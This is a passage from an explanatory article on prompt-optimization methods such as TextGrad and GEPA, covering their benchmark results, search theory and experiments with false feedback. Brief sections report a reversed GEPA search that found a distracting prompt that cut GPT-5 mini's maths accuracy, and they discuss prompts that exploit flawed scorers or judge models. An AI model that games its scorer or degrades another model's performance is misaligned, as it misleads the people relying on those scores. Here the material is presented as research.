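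For a single prompt, this takes an extra step to get much the same result as ProTeGi. The extra step is more useful when a system has several stages. Suppose the shop uses one model call to summarize each message and another to sort the summary, and the summary of the lamp message leaves out the missing refund. Rewriting the sorting prompt won't fix this. TextGrad can pass a critique from the answer back to the summary, and then to the prompt that produced the summary. This takes at most one extra model call for each link in the graph, and the same general instructions work for every application. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used the method to revise individual answers, pieces of code, molecules and radiotherapy plans.

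### The chain rule and its textual version

Backpropagation relies on the chain rule from calculus. If a setting *p* affects an output *y*, and *y* affects the loss *L*, then

$$\frac{dL}{dp}=\frac{dL}{dy}\cdot\frac{dy}{dp}$$

If a small increase in *p* raises *y* twice as much, and a small increase in *y* raises *L* three times as much, then the same increase in *p* raises *L* six times as much. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write their version as

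$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}=\nabla_{\mathrm{LLM}}\left(p,\;y,\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\right)$$

where *p* is now the prompt, *y* the answer, and ∂*L*/∂*y* the critique of the answer. The symbol ∇<sub>LLM</sub> stands for a request to a language model. The request contains these three texts and asks how to improve the prompt.

TextGrad writes a critique without measuring any equivalent of *dy*/*dp*, the factor that in calculus measures how the output responds to a change in the setting. For the shop, the equivalent would be how the task model's answer to the lamp message changes when the prompt changes. The optimizer model reads one prompt and one answer and guesses which change would have led to a better answer. The guess may be good, since language models have learned a lot about how language models respond to instructions. But unlike a derivative, which depends only on the function,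 the guess depends on the optimizer model's prior.

When a setting affects the loss in several ways, or several examples contribute to it, calculus adds the gradients, and opposing ones partly cancel. TextGrad instead concatenates the critiques. If one critique is that the rules need more detail and another is that the prompt should be shorter, the optimizer model has to handle the conflict.

Gradient descent then updates the setting with the rule

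$$p_{\text{new}}=p-\eta\,\frac{dL}{dp}$$

where η is the step size. For a smooth function and a small enough η, this is certain to reduce the loss unless the gradient is zero, because

$$L(p_{\text{new}})\approx L(p)-\eta\left(\frac{dL}{dp}\right)^{2}$$

and the last term is never negative.

Prompts have no equivalent of the step size η. Yuksekgonul and colleagues omit it from the gradient descent formula they give for comparison. Pryzant and colleagues leave the size of each edit to the optimizer model, and suggest that one could ask it for larger or smaller edits. But a small edit doesn't guarantee a small effect. In the OPRO experiments, combining two similar phrases gave a prompt that scored worse than either phrase alone.

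Gradient descent guarantees that a small step goes in the right direction. Prompt edits have no reliable small step and so no such guarantee, and an edit can follow a sensible critique exactly and still lower the score. TextGrad's code therefore tests each new prompt on validation examples and keeps it only if it scores higher than the previous one. Blind search relies on the same comparison.

A gradient also shrinks to zero when no small change would help, which indicates that the search can stop. Written critiques don't provide this signal. TextGrad asks the optimizer model how to improve the prompt, and ProTeGi asks for a fixed number of reasons why the prompt failed, so a model that follows instructions will criticize the prompt even when the cause of the error is a mislabelled example.

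Yuksekgonul and colleagues call gradients a metaphor, but they also call automatic differentiation a strong analogy for what TextGrad does. Melcer and colleagues later tested the analogy experimentally and rejected it. A practical weakness of TextGrad is that it doesn't check whether its critiques are correct. *TextualVerifier* (2025) added a check in which a language model breaks the reasoning into steps, generates alternative versions of them and takes a majority vote. Applying this check to the evaluation raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4% and required about six extra model calls on average.

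### TextGrad's results and its critic

For prompt optimization, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the task model and the stronger GPT-4o as the optimizer model, which wrote the critiques and the new prompts. Each search lasted 12 rounds with three training examples per round. They compared TextGrad with a step-by-step seed prompt and with an optimizer from DSPy, a framework for building software around language models. The DSPy optimizer collects problems the task model solved correctly and adds up to eight of these worked examples to the prompt. It tries ten random selections and keeps the best.

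| Task | Seed prompt | Randomly selected worked examples | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 77.8% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Sorting words | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GSM8K | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

The DSPy method selects good worked examples at random, without using critiques, yet it matched TextGrad on two of the three tasks. These two ties give no evidence that critiques improve accuracy more than random selection does. TextGrad's prompts were shorter, however, and therefore cheaper to use, and on GSM8K combining its instruction with DSPy's examples raised accuracy to 82.1%.

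On object counting, TextGrad had a clear lead. Its final prompt told the task model to list each item with its quantity and then add up the quantities. GPT-4o may have worked this out from GPT-3.5's mistakes, or it may have already known that listing items helps with counting. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not have GPT-4o write prompts for these tasks without critiques, so their results don't show how much the feedback helped beyond what GPT-4o, the stronger model, already knew.

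### GEPA: full traces and a varied pool

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined critiques with evolutionary search. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto. Like TextGrad, the method can optimize systems with several prompts. It keeps a pool of candidates that starts with only the seed prompt or, for a system with several stages, one seed prompt per stage. Each round has four steps.

1. The code picks a candidate from the pool, chooses one of its prompts to revise, and runs the candidate on three training examples.
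2. It records a full trace of each run, including the task model's reasoning and any use of tools. The scoring program returns a score and, where possible, a written explanation of it.
3. The optimizer model reads the current prompt, the traces and the explanations, diagnoses the problems and writes a new prompt. Its instructions also tell it to copy task-specific facts into the prompt.
4. The code runs the new version on the same three examples. If the average score has gone up, the new version joins the pool and the code tests it on the full validation set. Otherwise the code discards it.

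The test on three examples takes little compute but is unreliable. If the task model's answers were coin flips, a rewrite that changed nothing would pass about a third of the time. Accepting such a rewrite does limited harm, because its validation scores then determine how often the code builds on it. The test can also waste a round when the current prompt already gets all three examples right, since no rewrite can improve on a perfect score. The shop's seed prompt sorts 16 of 20 training messages correctly, so this would happen with about half of all random sets of three.

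Compilers and other testing programs often produce detailed messages before the outcome is reduced to a score, and GEPA passes these messages to the optimizer model. The GEPA project page calls such feedback the text equivalent of a gradient, although the method has no counterpart to the chain rule. Developers can also write feedback that explains an error to the optimizer model. For example, the shop's scoring program might return, "Wrong. The correct queue is billing. Returns handles goods and billing handles money." But a detailed account of the scoring could make a flawed scorer easier to exploit.

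GEPA chooses which candidate to revise with a method named after the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which doing better on one measure means doing worse on another. For each validation example, the code records which candidates have the highest score. It removes any candidate if another does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which that candidate is among the best.

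Suppose the shop has four validation messages, about a cracked lid, a late refund, a lost parcel and a password. Prompt A gets all but the refund right. Prompt B gets only the refund and the password right, and prompt C only the parcel and the password. The code removes C because A does at least as well on every message. A is among the best on three messages and B on two, so A has a 60% chance of being selected and B a 40% chance. A method that always revises the highest scorer would never return to B, and would have to find B's rule about refunds again.

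Agrawal and colleagues compared Pareto selection with two other selection rules on four benchmarks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, and keeping the rest of GEPA the same. Always revising the best candidate raised the average score by 6.1 points, beam search by 5.1 points and Pareto selection by 12.4 points. On these figures, about half of GEPA's improvement depended on how the code chose which prompts to revise. Pareto selection gives the optimizer model more varied prompts to work on, but doesn't make it any better at diagnosing errors.

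### One error in three requests

The lamp message reaches the optimizer model in a different form under each method:

| | ProTeGi | TextGrad | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accompanying messages | Three other errors | Two other messages, sorted correctly or not | Two other messages, sorted correctly or not |
| Task model's output | "returns" | The full response | The full response and the steps that led to it |
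| Information from the scorer | The correct queue | An evaluation of the answer | A score and any explanation the shop provides |
| Diagnosis | A critique of the prompt | A critique of the answer, then one of the prompt | Part of the request for a new prompt |
| Earlier prompts | Only the one under revision | The one under revision, and optionally earlier versions | Only the one under revision |

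All three methods show the optimizer model that this message belongs in billing, which OPRO leaves to chance. They differ mainly in how much evidence they give about the cause of the error. The labels "returns" and "billing" alone could point to a missing rule about refunds or to a task model that reacts to the words "sent back". A trace might contain the sentence "The customer has returned an item, so this belongs in returns", which supports the second explanation and suggests a more precise correction. A trace doesn't always show accurately how a model reached its answer, but it can reveal a faulty summary or a failed document search.

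GEPA and TextGrad also show the optimizer model some successes. Seeing these could discourage it from rewrites that fix one message and break another, such as the rule about money that sent a jacket return to billing. With only three messages per round, though, it will often not see a relevant success.

### GEPA's benchmark results

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the task model's weights. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely in future. These are the results with Qwen3 8B:

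| Benchmark | Seed prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (answering questions from several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (finding documents to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
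| LiveBench-Math (maths) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO by an average of 5.9 points across six benchmarks, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) round to 6 in the abstract they published at ICLR. The often-quoted figure of 10% covers only the first four benchmarks. On the two maths benchmarks, GEPA lost to GRPO by 6 points on one and won by less than one point on the other.

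That abstract also reports that GEPA beats MIPROv2 by more than 10 points, which is true on some benchmarks but not on average. The average lead was 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 points with GPT-4.1 mini. The abstract's example is a 12-point lead on AIME-2025, which has only 30 problems, so the difference is fewer than four problems, averaged over five attempts at each. GRPO's 6-point lead over GEPA on the same test is equally uncertain.

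GEPA used an average of 3,936 rollouts (runs of the system on one example) per benchmark, most of them for validation, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. The claim that GEPA can use 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where it found its best prompt after 678. These counts don't include calls to the optimizer model.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that GEPA learns faster because text carries more information than a single number. The results are consistent with this, but GEPA and GRPO didn't receive the same information. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback listed the relevant documents the system had not yet found, while GRPO received only scores. The 19-point difference on that benchmark therefore reflects both the extra information and the value of learning through prompts.

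The comparison with TextGrad is fairer in this respect, because Agrawal and colleagues gave it nearly the same feedback and a similar budget. With GPT-4.1 mini as the task model, the seed prompts averaged 53.0, MIPROv2 58.7, TextGrad 59.1 and GEPA 65.2. TextGrad's gain of 6.1 points is about the same as GEPA's gain when it always revised the best candidate, which is roughly how TextGrad works. This match suggests that GEPA's advantage over TextGrad comes largely from Pareto selection, but it may be a coincidence, because the two gains come from different task models and sets of benchmarks.

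An optional step that merges the prompts of two successful candidates raised the average to 66.4 with GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it from 54.9 to 52.4 with Qwen3 8B.

Unlike TextGrad's developers, Agrawal and colleagues appear to have used the same model in both roles, so the gains can't be due to a stronger optimizer model's knowledge. The prompts also transferred well to another model. Those that Qwen3 8B had written for itself raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, more than MIPROv2 or TextGrad achieved by optimizing for GPT-4.1 mini directly. GEPA's prompts may transfer better than APE's did because they contain detailed task instructions, which are useful to any model that can follow them.

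The same loop can also find prompts that make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA searched for instructions that lowered accuracy on AIME problems without contradicting the task. The winning prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary request. It cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of filling in its answer.

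The main experiments did not include a version of GEPA without feedback. The nearest substitute is MIPROv2 with worked examples turned off, because its optimizer model writes all the instructions before seeing any scores or failures. With GPT-4.1 mini, this version raised the average score by 4.1 points, compared with 12.2 for GEPA. On PUPA, MIPROv2's instructions raised the score from 78.6 to 91.9, while GEPA reached 94.5. On HotpotQA, they left it at the seed prompt's 38.0, while GEPA reached 69.0. The two methods also differ in their meta-prompts and search strategies, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. But we would expect these results if the optimizer model already knew most of what PUPA required and could learn what HotpotQA required only by seeing where the system failed.

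## What theory says a proposer can add to blind search

Developers' trials mostly measure the combined effect of the optimizer model's prior, the feedback and the selection step. Mathematical results about search define each contribution precisely enough to measure and put limits on some of them, but they can't show how large each one is for a particular model.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a search that tests items from a finite set, one at a time, and receives a score for each. They proved that all search procedures do equally well on average over every possible way of assigning scores to the items:

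$$\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,a_2)$$

Here *f* is one assignment of scores, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are any two search procedures, and *d<sub>m</sub>* is the sequence of scores after *m* tests. One of the procedures can be random choice, so no procedure beats random choice on this average.

For example, suppose there are three prompts, A, B and C, and each either passes or fails, so there are eight possible combinations of results. The search can test only two prompts. One procedure always tests A and B. Another tests A first, then B if A passed and C if A failed. Both find a passing prompt in six of the eight combinations. The second procedure's use of feedback doesn't help because A's result carries no information about B or C when all eight combinations are equally likely.

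Prompt search meets most of the theorem's conditions. A length limit makes the number of prompts finite, and a score out of 20 has only 21 possible values. Only distinct tests count in the theorem, so a loop that keeps proposing the same prompt, as OPRO did at low temperatures, can do worse than random choice. The theorem also covers methods such as GEPA, which show the optimizer model more than a score. The function *f* can assign each prompt a bundle of answers and explanations instead of a single number, and the same counting argument applies.

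The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to real tasks because real tasks don't resemble the average assignment of scores to items. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) points out that most possible assignments are unnatural and would never arise in practice. In most of them, removing a comma from a prompt would change its score as much as replacing the whole text. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when all assignments in a set are equally likely, all procedures tie if and only if shuffling the scores among the items always produces another assignment in the set. They also report that sets of problems met in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. For the shop, it would mean that candidate A and a string of random letters were equally likely to have the higher score.

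It doesn't follow that any particular method will work. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, emphasizes that the uniform average is a mathematical tool and was never meant as a description of the world. Knowing that real problems are not uniform still gives no reason to prefer one procedure to another, because the procedure has to fit the problems that actually occur. The probability that procedure *a* produces a given sequence of scores is

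$$P(d_m\mid m,a)=\sum_f P(d_m\mid f,m,a)\,P(f)$$

where *P(f)* is the probability of meeting problem *f*. The first factor describes the procedure and the second describes the world, and performance depends on how well they match.

A language model is a plausible source of such a match because it has learned from a great deal of human text, including instructions, and the task model has learned from similar text. But the match can't hold for every problem, since any procedure that beats random choice on some problems must lose to it by the same total amount on the others. An optimizer model that writes sensible instructions would probably never propose the garbled tweet-sorting prompt that beat a sensible one in Prasad and colleagues' experiments.

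The theorem also gives a general reason why feedback and prior overlap. The optimizer model can learn from one prompt's errors only if its prior predicts something about how other prompts will behave. The late-refund error, for example, is useful only if the optimizer model's prior predicts that a written rule about refunds will change the task model's answer.

### Counting contributions in bits

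Given a fixed request, the optimizer model samples prompts from a fixed probability distribution. A prompt is good if it reaches some target, such as 84 correct answers on the shop's 100 test messages, and *q* is the probability that a single draw is good. If the draws are independent, it takes 1/*q* draws on average to get the first good prompt, and the probability of getting at least one good prompt in *n* draws is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

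Suppose the optimizer model writes a good prompt once in 200 draws when it is given only the seed prompt, and one draw in ten when it is also given the four errors. A batch of eight then has a 57% chance of containing a good prompt, up from 4%. The errors have raised *q* by a factor of 20. If each doubling counts as one bit, that is log<sub>2</sub> 20, or about 4.3 bits.

The same unit can describe the whole search. Let *q*<sub>0</sub> be the chance that a random string is a good prompt, *q*<sub>1</sub> the optimizer model's chance without feedback, and *q*<sub>2</sub> its chance with feedback. Then

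$$\log_2\frac{1}{q_0}=\log_2\frac{q_1}{q_0}+\log_2\frac{q_2}{q_1}+\log_2\frac{1}{q_2}$$

On the right-hand side, the prior supplies the first term, the feedback supplies the second, and repeated sampling and selection have to supply the third. The first term is likely to be enormous because random strings are almost never usable instructions. This is why APE could work without showing its optimizer model any scores. The second term can be negative. In Pryzant and colleagues' grooming example, a critique led the optimizer model to write a prompt for the wrong task.

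The amount of information in feedback limits how much it can help. A score out of 20 has 21 possible values, so a procedure that works without the score could guess it and be right one time in 21. Seeing the score can therefore raise the chance of success by at most a factor of 21 over the best such procedure, which is equivalent to 4.4 bits. A pass or fail provides at most one bit. The correct queues for four messages can take 256 forms, which allows up to eight bits, and written explanations allow more. This supports Agrawal and colleagues' argument that models can learn more from text than from a number, although a ceiling doesn't show how much a model does learn. An optimizer model can also gain more than the ceiling if the feedback leads it to use knowledge it already had but hadn't applied.

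These figures depend on the chosen target, and bits don't convert into points of accuracy. Raising *q* from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about ten bits, but it makes no practical difference to a loop that tests eight prompts.

### What selection can do without feedback

Selection also changes which prompts come out of a search, and there is a limit on how far. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied a procedure that draws *n* texts from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

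$$D(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_p \pi_n(p)\,\log\frac{\pi_n(p)}{\pi(p)}$$

where π(*p*) is the probability that the model writes text *p*, and π<sub>*n*</sub>(*p*) is the probability that *p* comes out of the selection. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. Its limit is

$$D(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi)\le \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. For a batch of eight prompts the limit is 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits.

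This is less than three bits (log<sub>2</sub> 8) because only prompts at the very top of the range become eight times as likely. If good prompts are rare, keeping the best of eight draws does raise the chance of getting one by nearly a factor of eight. But a prompt of median quality becomes 16 times less likely to be selected, and the divergence is an average over all selected prompts. If *u* is the share of the model's prompts that score below a given prompt, selection multiplies that prompt's probability by *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected prompts gives the formula.

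Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher, selection can at most make the better output certain, a change of one bit, but the formula keeps growing with the number of draws. The formula is nearly exact when every output is improbable. If no prompt has a probability above 1 in 10,000, the error for eight draws is at most 0.011 nats. Long prompts written at a temperature of 1.0 probably come close to this condition. At temperature zero, the outputs are nearly identical, so selection has almost no effect. Tied scores, which are common with 20 validation messages, also reduce its effect.

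Drawing more prompts raises the limit slowly. A blind search that draws 1,600 prompts from one request, as many as a 200-step OPRO run tests, has a limit of 9.2 bits. That is about 7.5 bits more than a batch of eight, for 200 times as many prompts. Some of those bits also reflect luck, because the divergence includes any change in which prompts are selected, even a preference for prompts that happened to suit the validation messages.

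### Seeing the errors and keeping the fixes

An optimizer model that sees only a few failures per round may miss whole types of error. Suppose a task has 12 equally likely types and the code shows three random failures. The average number of types among them is

$$12\left[1-\left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^3\right]\approx 2.76$$

Seeing all 12 takes about 37 failures on average, or about 13 rounds of three. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after someone who buys packets until they have one of every coupon.

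In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same argument to criticize GEPA. For 20 errors of five types, the rarest with two errors, they calculated that a method shown three errors per round needs about 15 rounds to see every type with 95% probability. Their formula gives an upper bound, and ten rounds are enough if only one type is that rare and the others are about equally common. However, the calculation favors GEPA by assuming that it sees three errors per round. GEPA samples three training examples, and with the shop's seed prompt, three random messages contain an average of 0.6 errors.

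ESPO instead has a language model sort all the training errors into three to seven patterns before anyone edits the prompt. Adding only this step to GEPA raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.2%. These were single runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but its direction fits the argument.

The coupon calculation assumes that the failures stay the same from round to round, but parent inheritance changes them. Once a fix is in the prompt, that type of error mostly disappears from the failures, and the next sample comes from the types that remain. If the optimizer model fixed every type it was shown without breaking anything, a loop with 12 types would finish in about 5.2 rounds on average. A loop that restarts from the seed prompt could eventually show the optimizer model all 12 types, but each new prompt would reflect at most three of them, plus whatever the model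 guessed. On one 12-category task, Yang and Shi found that the optimizer model was shown 54% of the examples as failures over a run with inheritance, and 17% when each round restarted from the seed.

Inheritance would help even if the optimizer model saw no failures. Suppose a good prompt needs 12 house rules and a blind guess at each rule is right one time in four. Guessing all 12 at once takes about 17 million attempts on average. If the code keeps each correct rule and the search works on one rule at a time, the average is 48. The prompt serves as the loop's memory, and ordinary code maintains it by comparing scores. This calculation assumes that each correct rule raises the score by itself and that later edits leave earlier rules intact. Prompts often violate these assumptions. In the OPRO experiments, for example, combining two good phrases produced a bad one.

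### How a prior limits overfitting

A prior can also limit how far luck inflates the scores of prompts chosen on a small set of examples. In a common form of what statisticians call a PAC-Bayes bound, the following holds for prompt *p* with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$R(p)\le \hat R(p)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(p)}+\ln\frac{N}{\delta}}{2N}}$$

Here *R(p)* is the prompt's error rate on new data, *R̂(p)* is its error rate on *N* examples, and *P(p)* is the probability a prior assigned to the prompt before anyone looked at those examples. The square-root term allows for the possibility that the prompt did well on those examples by luck. If every possible prompt had the same tiny probability, this term would be too large to be useful. A language model gives natural-sounding prompts much higher probabilities, which makes the term smaller for them.

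Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied this idea to a few hundred examples, extending a 2023 method that had needed thousands. One of the prompts they found for detecting hate speech was "Is this hate speech?" With a prior that picks four words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula gives an allowance of 36 points for 200 examples at 90% confidence. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, given a one-sentence description of the prompt's purpose, assigned the prompt a probability of e<sup>−17.4</sup>, which lowers the allowance to 25 points.

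In their experiment, Madras and colleagues had ProTeGi minimize a related bound instead of the training error. The table gives the bounds as if each prompt had the same number of examples:

| What the search minimized | Information given to the prior | Resulting prompt | Bound on error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | A description of the task | A 30-word definition of hate speech | 95% | 14.1% |
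| The bound | None | "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | 73% | 14.9% |
| The bound | A description of the task | "Is this hate speech?" | 47% | 11.2% |
| The bound | Text fitted to earlier successful prompts | "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)" | 59% | 10.4% |

Even the best bound, 47%, is barely below the 50% error rate of a coin flip on a yes-or-no task. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that the shorter prompts are better. The result still helps explain one way a language model's prior can help a search generalize from few examples, by keeping the search close to prompts that are likely for the task in general.

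The guarantee requires the prior to be independent of the examples used to calculate the bound. A developer can fit the prior to one part of the data and calculate the bound on the rest. But if the language model was trained on a public dataset, the prior may not be independent of the examples in it.

This approach is less useful for the shop's house rules. A rule that sends late refunds to billing is improbable under any general prior, so the bound requires more evidence for it, even though the rule is correct. For a long prompt full of such rules, the bound would exceed 100% with 20 examples. A separate test set gives a much stronger guarantee for a single finished prompt. With the shop's 100 test messages, the allowance at 90% confidence is about 11 points, whatever the prompt contains.

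### Distance from the starting behaviour and scoring errors

All of these calculations treat a high score as success. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, examines what happens when the scorer is wrong. The paper compares three ways to raise a model's score: changing its weights, selecting among its answers, and rewriting its prompt. Its main quantity is the proxy gap, the average score minus the average true quality. Let *d* be the KL divergence between the model's new and original answers, averaged over inputs. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width *M*, the gap can change by at most

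$$M\sqrt{d/2}$$

If errors span one point (*M* = 1) and the divergence is 0.02 nats, the gap can grow by at most 0.1. Selecting the best of eight answers can produce a divergence of up to 1.20 nats, which allows the gap to grow by up to 0.78, so the guarantee is already weak.

Prompt edits have no comparable limit. Adding the three words "Always answer delivery" to the shop's prompt changes most of the answers, while a long paragraph of polite advice might change none. Limiting the words or edits per round makes prompts easier to review but doesn't give a useful value for *d*.

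A method's vulnerability to scoring errors depends on the direction in which it moves a model's behaviour, as well as how far. Wahi gives an example in which the method that can move the model further is less vulnerable. A model produces three equally likely answers, all worthless, and the scorer mistakenly gives one point to the second. One method can shift the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, a divergence of 0.280 nats from the starting point. Another can only shift them to 33%, 40% and 27%, a divergence of 0.013 nats. The first method moves the model away from the mistake, so the largest gap between its average score and the answers' true value is the 1/3 that the model started with. The second method's gap reaches 0.4.

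Two methods can be ranked when one can produce every behaviour that the other can, because the worst gap available to the broader method is then at least as large. For example, if training the weights could reproduce everything that a set of prompts can do, the worst case for training would be at least as bad as the worst case for those prompts. Wahi notes that this overlap has to be established for each comparison, and that the broader method may still fail to find the worst behaviour. A language model that writes prompts might find an exploit quickly if the exploit is already in its prior.

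Wahi also works through an artificial model with five possible answers and two flawed scorers. One scorer overrates two rare, poor answers. As selection draws more candidates, true quality rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at eight draws, then falls towards 0.10 as the worst answer takes over. A restricted method that stands in for prompt editing can't move far enough for that to happen, and ends at 0.60. The other scorer overrates an answer that is already common, and the restricted method then drives true quality down to 0.04. The example shows that both failures are possible but doesn't measure how often they happen with real prompts, though Wahi also reports a production case in which a prompt exploited a judging model's preferences.

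### The quantities left to experiment

None of these results gives a value of *q* for a real optimizer model. Hu and Tang's experiments come close to giving one, if we count any prompt that beats its predecessor as good. First rewrites usually succeeded on TREC, but each later improvement took about three to 25 attempts at the success rates they found. The drop shows that *q* depends heavily on the current prompt, so an experiment has to compare conditions from the same starting prompt.

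To measure what feedback adds, an experimenter could draw 100 prompts from the same optimizer model with feedback and 100 without, and score them all on separate data. If 20 are good with feedback and five without, the feedback added about two bits. But asking the model to correct a list of errors might lead it to write more detailed instructions, whatever the errors were. The experimenter could test this by replacing the real errors with false ones. If *q* rose just as much, the improvement would have come from the model's prior rather than from anything it learned about the task.

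## Experiments that withhold or falsify the feedback

If an optimizer model learns about a task from feedback, it should write worse prompts when the feedback is missing or false. Suppose someone altered the online shop's records so that late refunds appeared to belong in "account". An optimizer model that learns from errors would add a rule sending late refunds to "account", and accuracy on real messages would fall.

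Steady accuracy under false feedback wouldn't prove that the optimizer model ignores feedback. If an experimenter falsifies only the correct queue in an error report, the optimizer model still sees a real message, which reveals a lot about the task. Accuracy can also stay steady if the code tests every new prompt against the true queues, because it will then throw out most of the prompts that false feedback made worse.

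### False errors with GPT-4

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, first argued that the optimizer model's critiques reflect its prior more than the actual errors. They used GPT-4 as the optimizer and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B as the task models. The four BIG-Bench tasks were counting objects, following directions, spotting sarcasm and matching questions to answers. Every method used the same search, which started from ten prompts and tested about 100 more.

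Under these equal conditions, APE's resampling, which only rewords prompts, did about as well as the critique methods on many tasks and generally better than OPRO. This made Ma and colleagues suspect that the critiques weren't doing what they appeared to do. To test this, they reversed Llama 2's answers to the training questions and gave GPT-4 "errors" drawn from the reversed answers. When a question has two possible answers, reversal makes every right answer wrong and vice versa, so GPT-4 was explaining failures on questions that Llama 2 had answered correctly.

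Replacing the real errors with false ones made almost no difference. The test covered ProTeGi and a variant that summarizes the causes of the errors, each on four tasks, for eight comparisons. The best test accuracy with real errors and with false ones never differed by more than one point, and searches with either kind gained roughly 6 to 14 points over their starting prompts.

When GPT-4 sorted the critiques for the counting task into groups, the largest groups were also much the same for real and false errors, and for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. A common complaint was that the prompt didn't say to count "a" or "an" as one. It made up 12% of the critiques of false errors, 20% of those of Llama 2's real errors and 23% of those of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 sometimes made this complaint about prompts that already contained the instruction. The share of critiques that repeated a point from the same prompt's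 history rose from 58% in the second round to 98% by the eighth.

The repetition is weaker evidence than it looks. A critique counted as a repeat if it matched any earlier one, so the rate was bound to rise as the history grew. The task models were also bad at following instructions, so GPT-4 may have repeated some points because the task model still hadn't acted on them. When Ma and colleagues added a simple request to the prompts, such as including the word "Alright", Llama 2 complied 25% to 52% of the time and GPT-3.5 complied 27% to 39% of the time.

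The near-identical accuracy is harder to dismiss, but it also has limits as evidence. Only Llama 2's responses were false. GPT-4 still received real questions with their true answers, and the code still selected prompts by their true scores. The critiques also added something useful, since on most tasks, rewording the prompts from the first two rounds of critiques led to better results than rewording the starting prompts. Because real and false errors led to nearly the same accuracy, that benefit may have come from GPT-4's existing knowledge of counting or sarcasm. These models date from 2023, and a newer optimizer model might analyze errors more carefully.

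### Correct, false and missing answers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Melcer and colleagues ran a stricter test in 2025 on three datasets, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both optimizer and task model. GPQA Diamond contains 198 expert-level multiple-choice science questions. In Web of Lies puzzles, people accuse each other of lying, and the model has to say whether each of three people tells the truth, with "unknown" as a possible answer. Each Multistep Arithmetic problem defines the invented operators it uses. Searches started from a plain prompt such as "Answer the given multiple choice question" and ran for ten rounds, with three training questions per round.

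Melcer and colleagues ran each condition 30 times without a selection step. Each new prompt replaced the old one, whether or not it was better, so any improvement had to come from what the optimizer model wrote. They also ran each condition five times with a selection step, in which the code tested three new prompts per round on 50 validation questions and kept the best if it beat the current one.

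The optimizer model received the correct answers, false answers or no answers. A false answer was the next option in the list for GPQA, a random answer for Web of Lies, and the true number plus a random integer between −10 and 10 for arithmetic. The false answer to each question stayed the same throughout. The experiment tested each version with both a chain of three requests, as in TextGrad, and a single request for a better prompt. In a separate condition, the optimizer model received no questions and was simply asked to improve the prompt.

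The table gives p-values for the unvalidated runs. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the direction tested, if the two conditions were equally good. Where a cell has two values, the first is for chained critiques and the second is for the single request.

| Hypothesis tested | GPQA | Web of Lies | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers beat false answers | 0.25, 0.87 | 0.26, 0.68 | 0.23, 0.40 |
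| Correct answers beat no answers | 0.95, 0.87 | <0.001, 0.002 | 0.056, 0.95 |
| A bare request to improve beats the seed prompt | <0.001 | >0.999 | 0.002 |
| Chained critiques beat a bare request | 0.005 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

Melcer and colleagues ran several tests per dataset, so they required a p-value below 0.0125 in the first two rows and below 0.025 in the last two. No comparison between correct and false answers came close to these thresholds. The six p-values in the first row are distributed roughly as they would be if false answers did no harm.

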